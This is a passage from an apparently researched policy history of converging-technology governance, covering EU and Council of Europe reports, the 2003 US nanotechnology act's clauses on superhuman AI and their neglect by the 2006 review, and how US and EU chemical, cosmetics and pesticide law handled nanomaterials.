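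The group also wanted ethical reviewers of EU research proposals to consider the social effects of converging technologies. This recommendation would have had more direct force, but only over projects seeking public money. The group wanted a strict line between Europe's programme and military research too, but conceded that choosing peaceful goals was "no safeguard" against dual use (the use of civilian research for harm) or against the work of private companies and other countries. For those risks it called for trusted international monitoring and new treaties, which the Commission could not create alone.

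### The response in Brussels

The Commission put little of this into practice. According to Nordmann, none of the research programmes the group suggested started during the EU's 2002 to 2007 funding period, and the Commission launched only two small exploratory projects. It renamed its nanotechnology unit "Nano- and Converging Sciences and Technologies" but gave the subject no major budget. The United States did not create a large dedicated programme in those years either. The organisers of the 2001 workshop held three more conferences, the last in Hawaii in 2005.

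The subject drew more interest among people who study technology. The European Parliament's technology assessment office, STOA, commissioned a study from a group of five European institutes. Berloznik, Casert and colleagues (2006) completed the study, *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies*, that October. They reviewed the literature, interviewed four experts and organised a workshop in the Parliament on 27 June.

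The experts disagreed about what Europe should aim for. James Hughes, director of the World Transhumanist Association, which favoured enhancing human beings, argued that Europe would have to adopt the technologies to compete with Asia. Josephine Green, a director at the electronics company Philips, preferred a European project on energy and sustainability. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield worried that people were "sleepwalking into these technologies" while politicians thought about the next election.

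Dorette Corbey, the member of the Parliament who chaired the workshop, concluded that the public should have more say. She left STOA with questions to examine, including who was steering the technologies and how far anyone could contain them. The study was not binding and did not represent the Parliament's official position. It mainly kept the subject on STOA's agenda, and STOA then commissioned a study on human enhancement, published in 2009.

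Between 2006 and 2008, the EU funded a research project called CONTECS. Its members examined what converging technologies meant for the social sciences and humanities, and proposed an agenda for further research. Like the Parliament's study, the project could influence what scholars and funders looked at but could not require a company or laboratory to do anything.

### NBIC as a funding vision

There is a good case that NBIC was a vision for attracting research money rather than a description of science. Roco worked for a funding agency, and the main request in his report was to make NBIC a national research priority. After reviewing the literature, Berloznik and colleagues found that actual research was "much more mundane" than the roadmaps written in the "endless search for subsidies and new research markets". Use of the label is also poor evidence of a trend. Nordmann's group observed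 that funding gave scientists a major reason to call themselves nanotechnologists, and that anyone could produce impressive figures for converging technologies by relabelling existing projects.

But Berloznik and colleagues also found some real convergence. Laboratories had begun to combine the four fields, and journals were publishing the results. At Lund University in Sweden, surgeons, physicists, physiologists and cognitive scientists were developing an artificial hand that would respond to brain signals and return a sense of touch. In early experiments, patients had learned to control a virtual hand. The evidence did not support the larger claim that the four fields as a whole were merging into one.

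Even critics who accepted that NBIC was a vision had reason to examine it, because visions influence which projects receive money. Technologies such as nanotechnology have no fixed purpose, and Nordmann's group noted that people therefore judge them by "the visions that go into them" rather than by their results. The group wanted governments to assess the hopes behind a research programme at the start, when changing direction is still easy. This partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma, because governments can examine a vision long before the products exist.

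One of the small European projects was meant to find converging technologies that would help older people, a deliberate departure from the American goal of enhancing individuals. According to Nordmann, the participants nevertheless kept returning to nanotechnology, computing and the brain. One workshop on links between brains and machines concluded that these might help severely impaired patients but had nothing to offer most older people. This is a single case, reported by a man who had campaigned for the alternative, but it suggests that the American list of fields still narrowed the research of people who had rejected the American goal.

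Scrutiny also has drawbacks. Nordmann thinks the European debate helped make NBIC respectable by showing that it could be compatible with European values. The debate also concentrated on the most dramatic possibilities. Berloznik and colleagues describe one side as looking forward to enhanced humans and the other as fearing that technology would escape control, with both assuming exponential progress. This argument would have been little help to a regulator looking for a dangerous combination of two existing products. But ordinary laboratory work in 2006 was a poor guide to how fast AI would later advance, so a vision's distance from current research is not enough reason to dismiss it.

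### The 2008 code of conduct

In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanoscience and nanotechnology research. Nordmann's group had wanted its EuroSpecs process to prepare an international code for converging technologies, but the Commission had already raised the idea of a code in its 2004 nanotechnology strategy, and the one it issued covered only that field.

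The Commission asked researchers to work safely and openly, to take precautions in proportion to the possible harm, and to remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. It also asked research organisations to avoid enhancement that was addictive or served only to improve physical performance illicitly. This addressed one of the worries that the NBIC report had provoked, but it would not have covered most of the enhancements in that report.

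The code was a Commission recommendation, which is not binding in EU law, though governments could adopt it and funders could make it a condition of their grants. Binding duties came from rules on particular products, such as the EU's chemicals law. The code's practical influence seems to have been small. NanoCode, a later EU-funded project, found that many of the researchers, companies and officials it asked did not know the code well.

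The code also served a political purpose. At a conference on the code, Maurizio Salvi, an adviser to the Commission, presented ethics in research policy as part of Europe's response to global challenges. Nordmann interprets such efforts as attempts to build a European identity by making shared values part of laboratory work. If he is right, the Commission could benefit from publishing the code even if few scientists changed what they did.

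### The 2017 Council of Europe recommendation

Convergence returned to European politics in April 2017, this time centred on AI. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on technological convergence, AI and human rights. The Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, warned that the merging of the four NBIC fields affected both people's rights and the idea of what a human being is. It also said that lawmakers were finding it hard to keep up with science.

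Its requests were more specific than those of the earlier reports. People who create, own or manage an AI system should remain responsible for human rights violations, even if nobody directly ordered the harmful act. Every robot and AI system should stay under human control. People should be able to refuse profiling and location tracking, and an elderly or disabled person receiving care should be able to choose human contact over a robot. Most of these requests concern AI, computing and personal data. Nanotechnology and biotechnology appear in the reasons for acting but hardly at all in the proposed rules.

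The recommendation did not bind governments. The Assembly can only address such requests to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states and must reply but does not have to agree. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention binds the states that ratify it and requires them to manage the risks of AI systems, but it has no separate provisions for AI combined with biotechnology or nanotechnology.

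## The nanotechnology act of 2003 and its question about AI

The US Congress took up convergence in 2003, while it was preparing a law on nanotechnology research. Two popular works had alarmed the public. In a 2000 magazine essay, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, described a swarm of intelligent, self-copying machines that attacked people. On 9 April 2003, the House science committee held a hearing on what nanotechnology might do to society. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not share the fear of "gray goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they cover the world, but he wanted Congress to examine the likely consequences.

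### The hearing of April 2003

The first witness was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written two books on intelligent machines. He expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI to overlap increasingly, according to the hearing transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). He calculated that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. By then, he said, computers would have more capacity than the human brain, and scientists would be close to working out the brain's "software".

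Kurzweil opposed any broad ban, which he thought would drive research underground. He was somewhat reassured that programmers had kept computer viruses to a nuisance without any regulation. But in his written evidence he named self-replicating biotechnology as the most immediate danger, because a terrorist who altered a biological virus would not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. He wanted the government to give much higher priority to defences such as antiviral medicines.

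Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, questioned the witnesses about AI. He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe and recalled how soon the world needed controls on nuclear weapons after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He then asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre on the environmental effects of nanotechnology at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology's long-term effects, said 25 to 30. The political theorist Langdon Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never", and asked why the public should pay to create a successor species.

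The three numerical answers correspond to dates between 2028 and 2048. They were quick guesses, and Sherman joked that nobody would remember them in ten years. Colvin herself said later in the hearing that forecasts so far ahead could not be accurate. She wanted research on what nanoparticles do in the body, because people were already putting them on their skin in cosmetics.

### The AI clauses

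The bill summary that committee members had in April mentioned research on "societal and ethical concerns" but not AI. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* that President George W. Bush signed on 3 December mentioned AI twice. The timing suggests that Sherman's questions had some influence, though the transcript does not prove it.

The first clause requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that researchers consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" while they develop the technology. These concerns include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity".

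The second clause, section 5(c), ordered a study from the National Research Council, which did most of the National Academies' advisory work for the government. The study had to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for developing nanotechnology responsibly. Congress listed six subjects: self-replicating machines, the release of such machines into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the development of AI. The list did not include the toxicity of nanomaterials, although the law allowed the study to cover other subjects.

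Congress had therefore asked an official body to examine a possible interaction risk. But it asked only about nanotechnology's contribution to AI, and it gave no regulator new power to act on the answer. The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies between 2005 and 2008. About $25 million of this, or 0.7 per cent, was for the Environmental Protection Agency, the only one of the five that is mainly a regulator.

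The original law, as reproduced in the National Research Council's *Statement of Task*, required the section 5(c) study of this question only as part of the first general review of the nanotechnology programme. The reviews were to take place every three years, an interval that Congress later changed to four.

### The 2006 review

The National Research Council appointed a committee of 23 people, mostly from universities and technology companies. In its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee declined to answer the question about AI. It grouped AI with "similar topics popularized in science fiction" and judged it "premature and speculative at best" to assess the need for standards in such areas. It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", by which it meant environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects.

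There were good reasons to study the environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects of nanomaterials. Workers were already handling them, and two studies had found that carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of mice and rats in ways that ordinary carbon particles did not. Yet publications on fine particles produced unintentionally, such as soot, outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1. The committee concluded that nobody could yet assess the danger rigorously, and advised some precautions in the meantime. The only formal recommendation in its chapter on responsible development was to expand EHS research.

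At the committee's workshop in March 2005, the philosopher George Khushf discussed the plans to merge the four NBIC fields. He described a tension between defining nanotechnology narrowly enough to study it easily and thinking broadly enough to notice how far the combined fields might change human abilities. He warned that people who considered each part separately would not see the larger change coming. The committee printed a summary of his talk in an appendix and described attention to such issues as "critical". It also named the convergence of the four fields as one reason why responsible development was hard to assess, but it recommended nothing on the subject.

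### Testing the committee's choice

The committee was more willing to speculate about manufacturing than about AI. Congress had also asked whether manufacturers could use molecules that assemble themselves. After answering that question, the committee chose to examine a much more speculative one, whether machines might one day build large, complex products atom by atom. It found few relevant experiments and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would achieve, but it suggested how researchers could find out more. It also calculated that if the smallest features made in chip factories kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years. The National Research Council could have treated AI the same way, by setting out what was known, what was unknown and which results would change that assessment.

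Nanotechnology was also connected to AI in a more ordinary way than in science fiction, through the computer chips that run AI programs. The committee reported that the newest factories were already making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide. An Intel representative told the workshop that the chipmaker had begun using transistors narrower than 100 nanometres five years earlier.

Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage gives a rough check on how foreseeable the next steps were. Dividing 90 nanometres by 5.6 gives about 16 after one decade, and dividing again gives about 3 after two. Chipmakers introduced generations they called "14-nanometre" in the mid-2010s and "3-nanometre" in the early 2020s. Those names had become marketing labels by then, and the real parts were larger, but each generation still fitted more computing onto a chip. Engineers used such chips to train the large neural networks behind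 today's AI.

The software was a much weaker signal in 2006. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a desert course of about 210 kilometres in a race organised by a US defence research agency, a year after every entrant had failed. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a method for training neural networks with many layers, but its importance became clear only later.

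Specialists' views were also far from Kurzweil's. In July 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI research. In an informal poll there, 41 per cent of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

Given this evidence, the committee was right not to propose standards for superhuman AI. Rules written in 2006 might well have covered the wrong technology. Kurzweil, for example, expected progress to come from scanning and copying the brain, but the systems that later succeeded learned from huge collections of text and images.

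But Congress had also asked about the need for strategies, and a useful one could have taken little work. The committee could have listed some signs that would make the question more urgent, such as a single program learning many unrelated tasks, and asked each later review to check for them. It could reasonably have said that it was too early and that the question should be reviewed again in three years. Instead it called the subject premature, and because the law required the study only once, nobody had a duty to return to the question when that changed.

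### The dispute over speculative ethics

Nordmann, who had drafted the European report on converging technologies, defended this kind of restraint on philosophical grounds in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He criticised a common pattern of argument. A writer says that if a certain technology becomes possible, society will face a certain moral problem, then discusses the problem as though it were already on its way and needed an answer now.

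One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might be comparable to murder. That conditional may be true, but enthusiasts drop the "if", so that anyone who doubts whether research can stop ageing seems indifferent to people's deaths. They treat doubt about the science as a moral failing, without offering any evidence that the science will work.

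Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so debating immortality or mind-reading machines leaves less time for technologies that are already changing people's lives. Speculation may even help a technology's promoters, since debating whether people should live forever means taking for granted that the technology could make this possible.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She agreed that people should use ethical concern carefully but denied that this rules out speculative cases. If ethicists discussed only what was well established, scientists would have no ethical guidance while choosing what to develop. Some of the most important debates would also disappear, because imaginary cases help people work out what they value. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever matters most, which can include remote possibilities.

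An example shows both the strength and the weakness of Roache's reply. Suppose one technology has a 50 per cent chance of injuring 1,000 people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of injuring a million. The expected number of injuries is 500 for the first and 10,000 for the second, so the less likely harm deserves more attention. But if that 1 per cent were really one in a million, the expected number of injuries would be one. In 2006, nobody had a good way to tell which of these probabilities was closer to the truth for superhuman AI. The size of the possible harm was therefore a reason to look for better evidence, but it was not enough to show that AI should take priority over toxicity.

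Kurzweil's testimony partly supports both philosophers. His forecast of rapid growth in computing held up well. He also predicted that the technologies of the 2020s would make almost any product for pennies a pound and keep people's bodies healthy indefinitely, and in late 2026 neither is close. Nordmann was right that a vivid scenario proves nothing, but the committee could have judged each prediction by the evidence behind it. Dismissing the whole subject as speculation ignored the difference between the forecast about chips, which decades of measurements supported, and the one about cheap atom-by-atom manufacturing, for which nobody had built the tools.

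### Speed and reflection in the act

Besides the study, the act addressed social concerns by requiring social research within the nanotechnology programme itself. The National Science Foundation had tried to encourage such research in 2001 by inviting proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology as part of its general competition, but it received few and funded none. According to a National Academy of Sciences review quoted in the briefing paper for the House Committee on Science, this was because social scientists had to compete directly with physicists and engineers, and the committees judging the proposals included no social scientists.

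The act required the government to fund research on social concerns, and the new nanotechnology research centres had to include activities that addressed them. Social research was to be integrated with the laboratory work "insofar as possible". The programme also had to hold regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels.

Erik Fisher, a policy researcher, and Roop Mahajan, a mechanical engineer, studied these provisions while both were at the University of Colorado. In *Contradictory intent?* (2006), they considered integration the most radical of the four measures. Reports on social concerns can be ignored, and a research centre can run an ethics project alongside a laboratory without either affecting the other. Integration would let social concerns change a technology while engineers were still designing it.

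They also found a conflict in the law, because other provisions required the programme to ensure American leadership, improve industrial competitiveness and speed up private companies' use of nanotechnology. The act therefore "appears to prescribe both hastiness and reflection", without indicating which should prevail. The two aims are compatible when early reflection prevents a public backlash, as many in Congress hoped it would after the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but they conflict when reflection suggests that a company should wait.

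Fisher and Mahajan offered two interpretations of the clause on superhuman AI. Congress may have included it as a sincere precaution, because the possible consequences were grave even if unlikely, or as an empty concession to calm people whose worries legislators considered irrational. Some evidence favours the second interpretation. The House science committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 per cent of the money for research on social and ethical implications, as the genome programme did. But President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, described the provisions on social concerns as "heavy machinery" and a sign of extraordinary interest in Congress.

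Even without a set-aside, the agencies planned to spend about 4 per cent of their 2006 nanotechnology budget on ethical, legal and social issues, and another 3.7 per cent on environmental, health and safety research. But the 4 per cent included communication with the public, and the agencies could still reduce that share.

### Anticipatory governance at Arizona State University

The largest result of the provisions on social research was two centres that the National Science Foundation established in 2005, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Arizona State University. The Arizona centre, called the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, received about $6 million for its first five years and later won a second grant. David Guston, a political scientist, directed it.

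Guston and his colleagues, including Fisher, who had moved to Arizona, responded to the Collingridge dilemma by organising their work around anticipatory governance. They divided anticipatory governance into foresight, public engagement and integration.

For foresight, the centre's staff wrote short descriptions of imaginary but plausible products and asked scientists and others to criticise them. Using several scenarios helps people notice which choices matter in many possible futures. It also partly answers Nordmann's objection, because nobody has to treat any one scenario as what will happen.

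The centre's best-known public engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. Seventy-four members of the public met in person at six places across the United States, then continued their discussion online. They discussed the use of converging NBIC technologies to enhance human beings, a question on the list in section 5(c) that the National Research Council had skipped. The panels worried about whether regulation would be effective, and generally thought that treating illness should come before enhancing healthy people. But they could only send their conclusions to policymakers, who had no obligation to reply.

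Integration meant having social researchers and ethicists work alongside scientists. Guston thought the three parts should support one another. For instance, citizens might debate a question raised by a scenario, and a researcher could then take their concerns into a laboratory.

### Social researchers in laboratories

Fisher had begun testing integration in Mahajan's engineering laboratory at Colorado before he moved to Arizona. He called the method midstream modulation. Decisions about funding come "upstream" of research and decisions about products and regulation come "downstream", but scientists make many small choices in between, such as which material to use or how to dispose of waste. Fisher wanted to find out whether talking about those choices as they arose could change them.

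Fisher joined the laboratory's meetings and repeatedly interviewed the researchers about their current work. He structured the interviews around the opportunity or problem the researcher faced, the considerations that bore on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes, but he did not tell the researchers what to choose. For example, a student choosing a catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes might first mention cost and yield. Fisher's questions could then lead the student to consider toxicity, and whether another catalyst would work.

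He reported several practical changes at Colorado, including a different catalyst, altered experimental equipment and safer ways of handling and disposing of materials. These changes are small, but social research on technology seldom leads to changes like these. They also show how scientists can reconsider a safety question without stopping their work.

A larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, began in 2009 with money from the National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students in the social sciences and humanities each worked in two laboratories, usually one in their own country and one abroad, for about 12 weeks per laboratory. The twenty laboratories were in North America, Europe and Asia and covered several fields besides nanotechnology. The students used the same four-part scheme and recorded how the scientists' decisions and explanations changed over time.

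Fisher and his colleagues found that many scientists became more aware of the social side of routine decisions. Some changed their experiments, safety practices or research plans, and some said the conversations had given them new technical ideas. Reflection did not have to slow the research down, which was encouraging because many of the scientists had expected the visitors to be a distraction.

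The findings are limited because the laboratories had agreed to take part and were probably more open to such questions than most. The evidence came largely from the visitors' own notes and interviews, and Mahajan, who headed the first laboratory, was also Fisher's co-author. It is also hard to know which changes would have happened anyway, or whether they lasted after the visitor left. At the 2003 hearing, Winner had warned that ethicists who work closely with scientists become too "cozy" with them and raise only trivial issues. Visitors still face this risk because they depend on the scientists' goodwill for access.

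The laboratories had no way to pass their results to a regulator, and no regulator is known to have based a rule or decision on them. The studies had more influence on funders. In 2013 Britain's main funder of engineering research adopted a framework in which it asks scientists to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, and the European Commission promoted similar ideas as "responsible research and innovation". These programmes encouraged scientists to think about consequences but gave nobody new authority over companies.

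The method is also badly suited to some interaction risks. A scientist who grows nanotubes can choose a less toxic catalyst, but cannot decide how a chipmaker will use the material years later or what kind of AI another company will train on the chips. No laboratory works on the whole combination, so better decisions in each one may leave the combined risk unchanged.

### The act after twenty years

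Congress has amended the act several times, but both AI clauses remained as of December 2022. In 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the act's advisory panel since 2004, proposed that Congress repeal or revise the act. The advisers considered nanotechnology a mature field that had become part of many others and no longer needed the same special coordination. Repeal would also remove the duty to consider AI that exceeds human capacity, a subject that has become far more pressing since 2003.

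The National Academies' 2025 review of the nanotechnology programme focused on research infrastructure, such as the shared laboratories and expensive instruments that scientists and small companies use. It did not revisit the question about AI, and the law did not require it to, because Congress had asked for a study of that question only once.

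## Nanomaterials under chemical, pesticide and medicines law

Companies were selling nanomaterials well before social researchers had finished studying the laboratories that developed them. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes an online inventory of consumer products said to contain nanomaterials. The inventory grew from 212 products in March 2006 to 1,317 in March 2011, and many of them contained tiny particles of silver. Regulators in the United States and Europe mostly used existing laws on chemicals, pesticides, cosmetics and medicines, and adapted them where they did not fit, although some critics wanted a new agency for nanotechnology.

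### When a nanomaterial counts as a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce. A company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the inventory must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and EPA can then restrict the chemical or require tests. Companies can generally start making a listed chemical without notifying EPA. A company making a nanoscale form of a listed chemical therefore generally had to give notice only if that form counted as a new chemical.

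Under EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), a chemical is new if its molecular identity is new. Molecular identity means the types and number of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space, but not particle size. For example, the white pigment titanium dioxide forms several kinds of crystal, and EPA treats two of them, anatase and brookite, as separate chemicals because their atoms are arranged differently. But anatase ground into particles 20 nanometres wide is still the same chemical. Silver was on the inventory, so nanosilver was an existing chemical. Carbon nanotubes were new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond.

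EPA's test followed the wording of the act but left out the size-dependent properties for which most nanomaterials are made. Hansen and colleagues thought EPA was looking at the problem too much as a chemist would. Under the same test, once a new nanoscale chemical has passed review and entered the inventory, other companies can make it in any size as an existing chemical. EPA can close this gap by requiring notice of a "significant new use", as it did for several carbon nanotubes, but it has to write a rule to do so.

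The law worked better for nanomaterials that did count as new. *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that EPA has reviewed almost 300 notices for them since January 2005. EPA has let companies make these materials under conditions such as protective equipment for workers, no releases into rivers or lakes, and no uses beyond those in the notice. It sets these conditions because it has too little data to assess the materials fully.

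For existing chemicals, EPA could not order safety tests without first showing that a material might be dangerous, which it could hardly do without test results. Hansen and colleagues call this a "classic regulatory paradox". Congress eased the problem in 2016 by allowing EPA to order tests when it needs data for a formal review.

### The voluntary programme of 2008

EPA began by asking companies for information on existing chemicals. In January 2008 it opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. In the program's basic part, companies would send EPA what they already knew about their nanomaterials, including how they made, used and handled them. In the in-depth part, they would help produce new test data.

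EPA (2007) had forecast 240 submissions from 180 businesses over three years, with 144 of the submissions in the first year. It estimated that there were 600 nanotechnology manufacturers, 120 of them large and 480 small, and assumed that half of the large companies would report on two materials each and a quarter of the small ones on one. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) counted 29 companies and trade associations that had reported on 123 materials by 8 December 2008, more than ten months after the program's launch.

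The number of materials reported was fairly close to the first-year forecast, but the number of participants was far below it. The forecast was also a weak standard, because EPA had assumed the participation rates. The programme's coverage of the market is a more useful measure. EPA compared the submissions with two public databases and estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The databases were unreliable, because some listed products might contain no nanomaterial and some materials might be available only to order. But even if the databases listed twice as many materials as companies sold, about 80 per cent would still have gone unreported.

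Most of the reports EPA did receive covered uses and handling, and very few included toxicity studies. Four companies joined the in-depth part, although EPA had hoped for between five and 25 at any one time. EPA still called the programme a success, partly because it had led the agency to several companies that should have notified EPA about new chemicals. But the agency also concluded that most companies were unwilling to test their materials voluntarily.

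Richard Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, thought EPA should have expected this. More than three years earlier, a group that included companies and campaigners had advised EPA to prepare compulsory reporting rules as a backstop and to limit the basic part to six months, but it did neither. Britain's voluntary scheme did even worse, with 13 submissions in two years. Companies had little reason to take part, because reporting a hazard might invite regulation, while competitors that stayed silent lost nothing.

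### The 2017 reporting rule

EPA made reporting compulsory nine years after opening the voluntary programme. Under EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a company must report once on each nanomaterial, stating what it is, how much is made, how it is made, the likely exposure of people and the environment, and any health and safety information the company has. The company does not have to do any testing. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the rule applies whatever amount the company makes.

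EPA's reporting rule covers solids in which particles of 1 to 100 nanometres make up at least 1 per cent of the weight, provided the company chose that size for a property that larger particles lack. A modified material needs another report if it has a new shape or coating. Otherwise, it needs one only if the company deliberately changed its process and both the average particle size and a property relevant to safety shifted by more than seven times their normal variation. These conditions prevent small differences between batches from triggering new reports.

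Bergeson and Hutton report that EPA had received 90 notifications in total by May 2025, only one of them in the previous twelve months. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) had lowered the expected number of responses from 1,043 a year to 285, which was still much too high.

The exemptions may explain part of the shortfall. The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million and materials that EPA has already reviewed as new chemicals. EPA's 2007 forecast used an estimate that 80 per cent of nanotechnology manufacturers had fewer than 20 staff. A company with 20 staff would need sales of $550,000 per employee to reach the threshold, so many of these manufacturers would be exempt. Other companies may have ignored the rule, or EPA may have overestimated the market, and the total of 90 is not enough to determine which explanation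 matters most.

### The European definition and REACH

REACH, the EU chemicals law, puts more of the burden on companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before selling it. From ten tonnes a year, the company must also complete a chemical safety assessment. But REACH did not originally specify whether a nanomaterial was a separate substance. One group of companies began collecting data on carbon nanotubes as new substances, while another, including Bayer and Arkema, treated them as ordinary graphite.

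In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" for use across EU law and policy. It covered any natural, accidental or manufactured material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions.

Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose half the particles in a powder are spheres 50 nanometres wide and half are spheres of the same material 5,000 nanometres wide. Each large sphere is 100 times wider and therefore a million times heavier. The powder is a nanomaterial under the European definition, but the small spheres make up only about a millionth of its weight, far below the 1 per cent needed for the American reporting rule.

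Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the chapter, objected that a single definition for every purpose might miss what makes a material risky, since materials don't suddenly become dangerous at 100 nanometres. Hermann Stamm, of the Commission's research centre, replied that the aim was to identify materials that deserved attention, whether or not they proved harmful. His argument supports using a definition to trigger a closer look, but not to decide whether a product is safe.

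The Commission revised its definition of nanomaterials in 2022. It kept the size range and the 50 per cent threshold, but removed the option to lower the threshold in special cases. It limited the definition to solid particles, excluded single molecules, and replaced a short list of very thin carbon materials with a general rule for tubes and sheets less than one nanometre thick. Like the 2011 version, the new definition is a recommendation, so it binds companies only where a law adopts it.

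The EU amended the technical annexes of REACH in 2018, and the changes applied from January 2020. A company that registers a substance must now describe each of its nanoscale forms, or each group of similar ones, by size, shape, surface treatment and surface area. It must also show that its safety data apply to those forms. Before the changes, a company could submit data on an ordinary powder and leave regulators unsure whether the data were relevant to the nanoscale version.

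The registration threshold stayed at one tonne a year per company. A company that makes 800 kilograms of a nanomaterial a year, and no other form of the same substance, does not have to register it. If the company also makes 300 kilograms of the ordinary form, its total is 1,100 kilograms, so it must register the substance and describe both forms. But ten companies could each make 800 kilograms, or 8 tonnes in total, without any of them having to register. They would still have duties under other laws, such as protecting their workers and labelling the material if they know it to be hazardous.

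Weight may also be the wrong measure. For spheres of the same material, halving the diameter doubles the surface area per kilogram. Particles 20 nanometres wide are a thousandth the width of 20-micrometre particles, so 800 kilograms of them have as much surface as 800 tonnes of the larger ones. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, and Hansen and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which surface area predicted harm to rats' lungs better than weight did. Two later studies found no such link. This evidence supports a lower tonnage trigger for nanomaterials, but it is too mixed to justify replacing weight with surface area for all of them. Australia chose a simpler remedy in 2011, removing several of its small-quantity exemptions for new nanoscale chemicals.

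### Cosmetics rules and France's register

The EU acted earlier on cosmetics, which people put on their skin. A regulation adopted in 2009 requires companies to print "nano" in brackets after each nanoscale ingredient, whatever the amount. Since 2013 companies have generally also had to notify the Commission six months before selling a cosmetic with such an ingredient and provide safety data, which it can refer to its scientific advisers. This process led the EU to prohibit several nanoscale ingredients in cosmetics in 2024, including forms of copper, gold and platinum.

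The cosmetics regulation has its own definition of a nanomaterial, which covers only intentionally made materials that are insoluble or persist in the body. A material could therefore be a nanomaterial under REACH but not under cosmetics law.

To find out which nanomaterials were on its market, France has since 2013 required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare the amount and its uses to a national register. The health and safety agency ANSES, which runs the register, complained in 2020 that many declarations were of poor quality. Other countries, including Belgium and Denmark, set up their own registers. The Commission decided against one for the whole EU and instead paid for a public website, opened in 2017, that gathers existing information.

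The company making 800 kilograms a year would have very different duties under these rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Duty of the company making 800 kg |
|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | One tonne a year of all forms of the substance | None, unless it makes other forms that bring the total to a tonne |
| French register | 100 grams a year | Declare every year |
| US reporting rule | Any amount, if the company has sales of at least $11 million and is not otherwise exempt | Report once for each form |
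| EU cosmetics rules | Any amount in a cosmetic | Notification and a "nano" label, from whoever sells the cosmetic |

### Nanosilver and pesticide law

US pesticide law applies to substances sold to kill pests, including bacteria on clothes and kitchen surfaces. In the mid-2000s Samsung sold a washing machine designed to kill bacteria by passing an electric current through silver plates, which released silver ions (electrically charged atoms) into the wash. In 2005 EPA classified the machine as a device. Devices such as mousetraps, which control pests by physical means, do not need registration.

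Sewage works operators objected because they rely on bacteria to clean water, and silver that kills bacteria in a washing machine can also kill them in a treatment plant. Hansen and colleagues cite evidence that less than a milligram of silver particles per litre can slow the growth of some of these bacteria. EPA changed its position in late 2006, and in September 2007 it published a notice that machines releasing silver ions to kill bacteria need registration, because the silver does the killing. The agency added that it was not regulating nanotechnology. Samsung had used the name "Silver Nano", but EPA had no evidence that the machine used nanoparticles.

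In 2008 EPA fined a Californian company $208,000 for selling computer mice and keyboards with an unregistered silver coating that it said killed germs. The coating counted as a pesticide mainly because of that claim, so a company that kept the same coating but stopped advertising the effect might avoid registration. Also in 2008, campaign groups petitioned EPA to regulate nanosilver products more broadly. EPA replied in 2015, after the groups had sued over the delay. It agreed that nanosilver products intended to kill microbes needed registration, but refused most of the groups' other requests.

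Manufacturers also asked EPA to register nanosilver itself. The law lets EPA register a new pesticide conditionally, so that a company can sell it while producing missing safety data, if the pesticide will not do unreasonable harm in the meantime and its use is in the public interest. EPA granted two conditional registrations, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged both in the federal appeals court for the western states.

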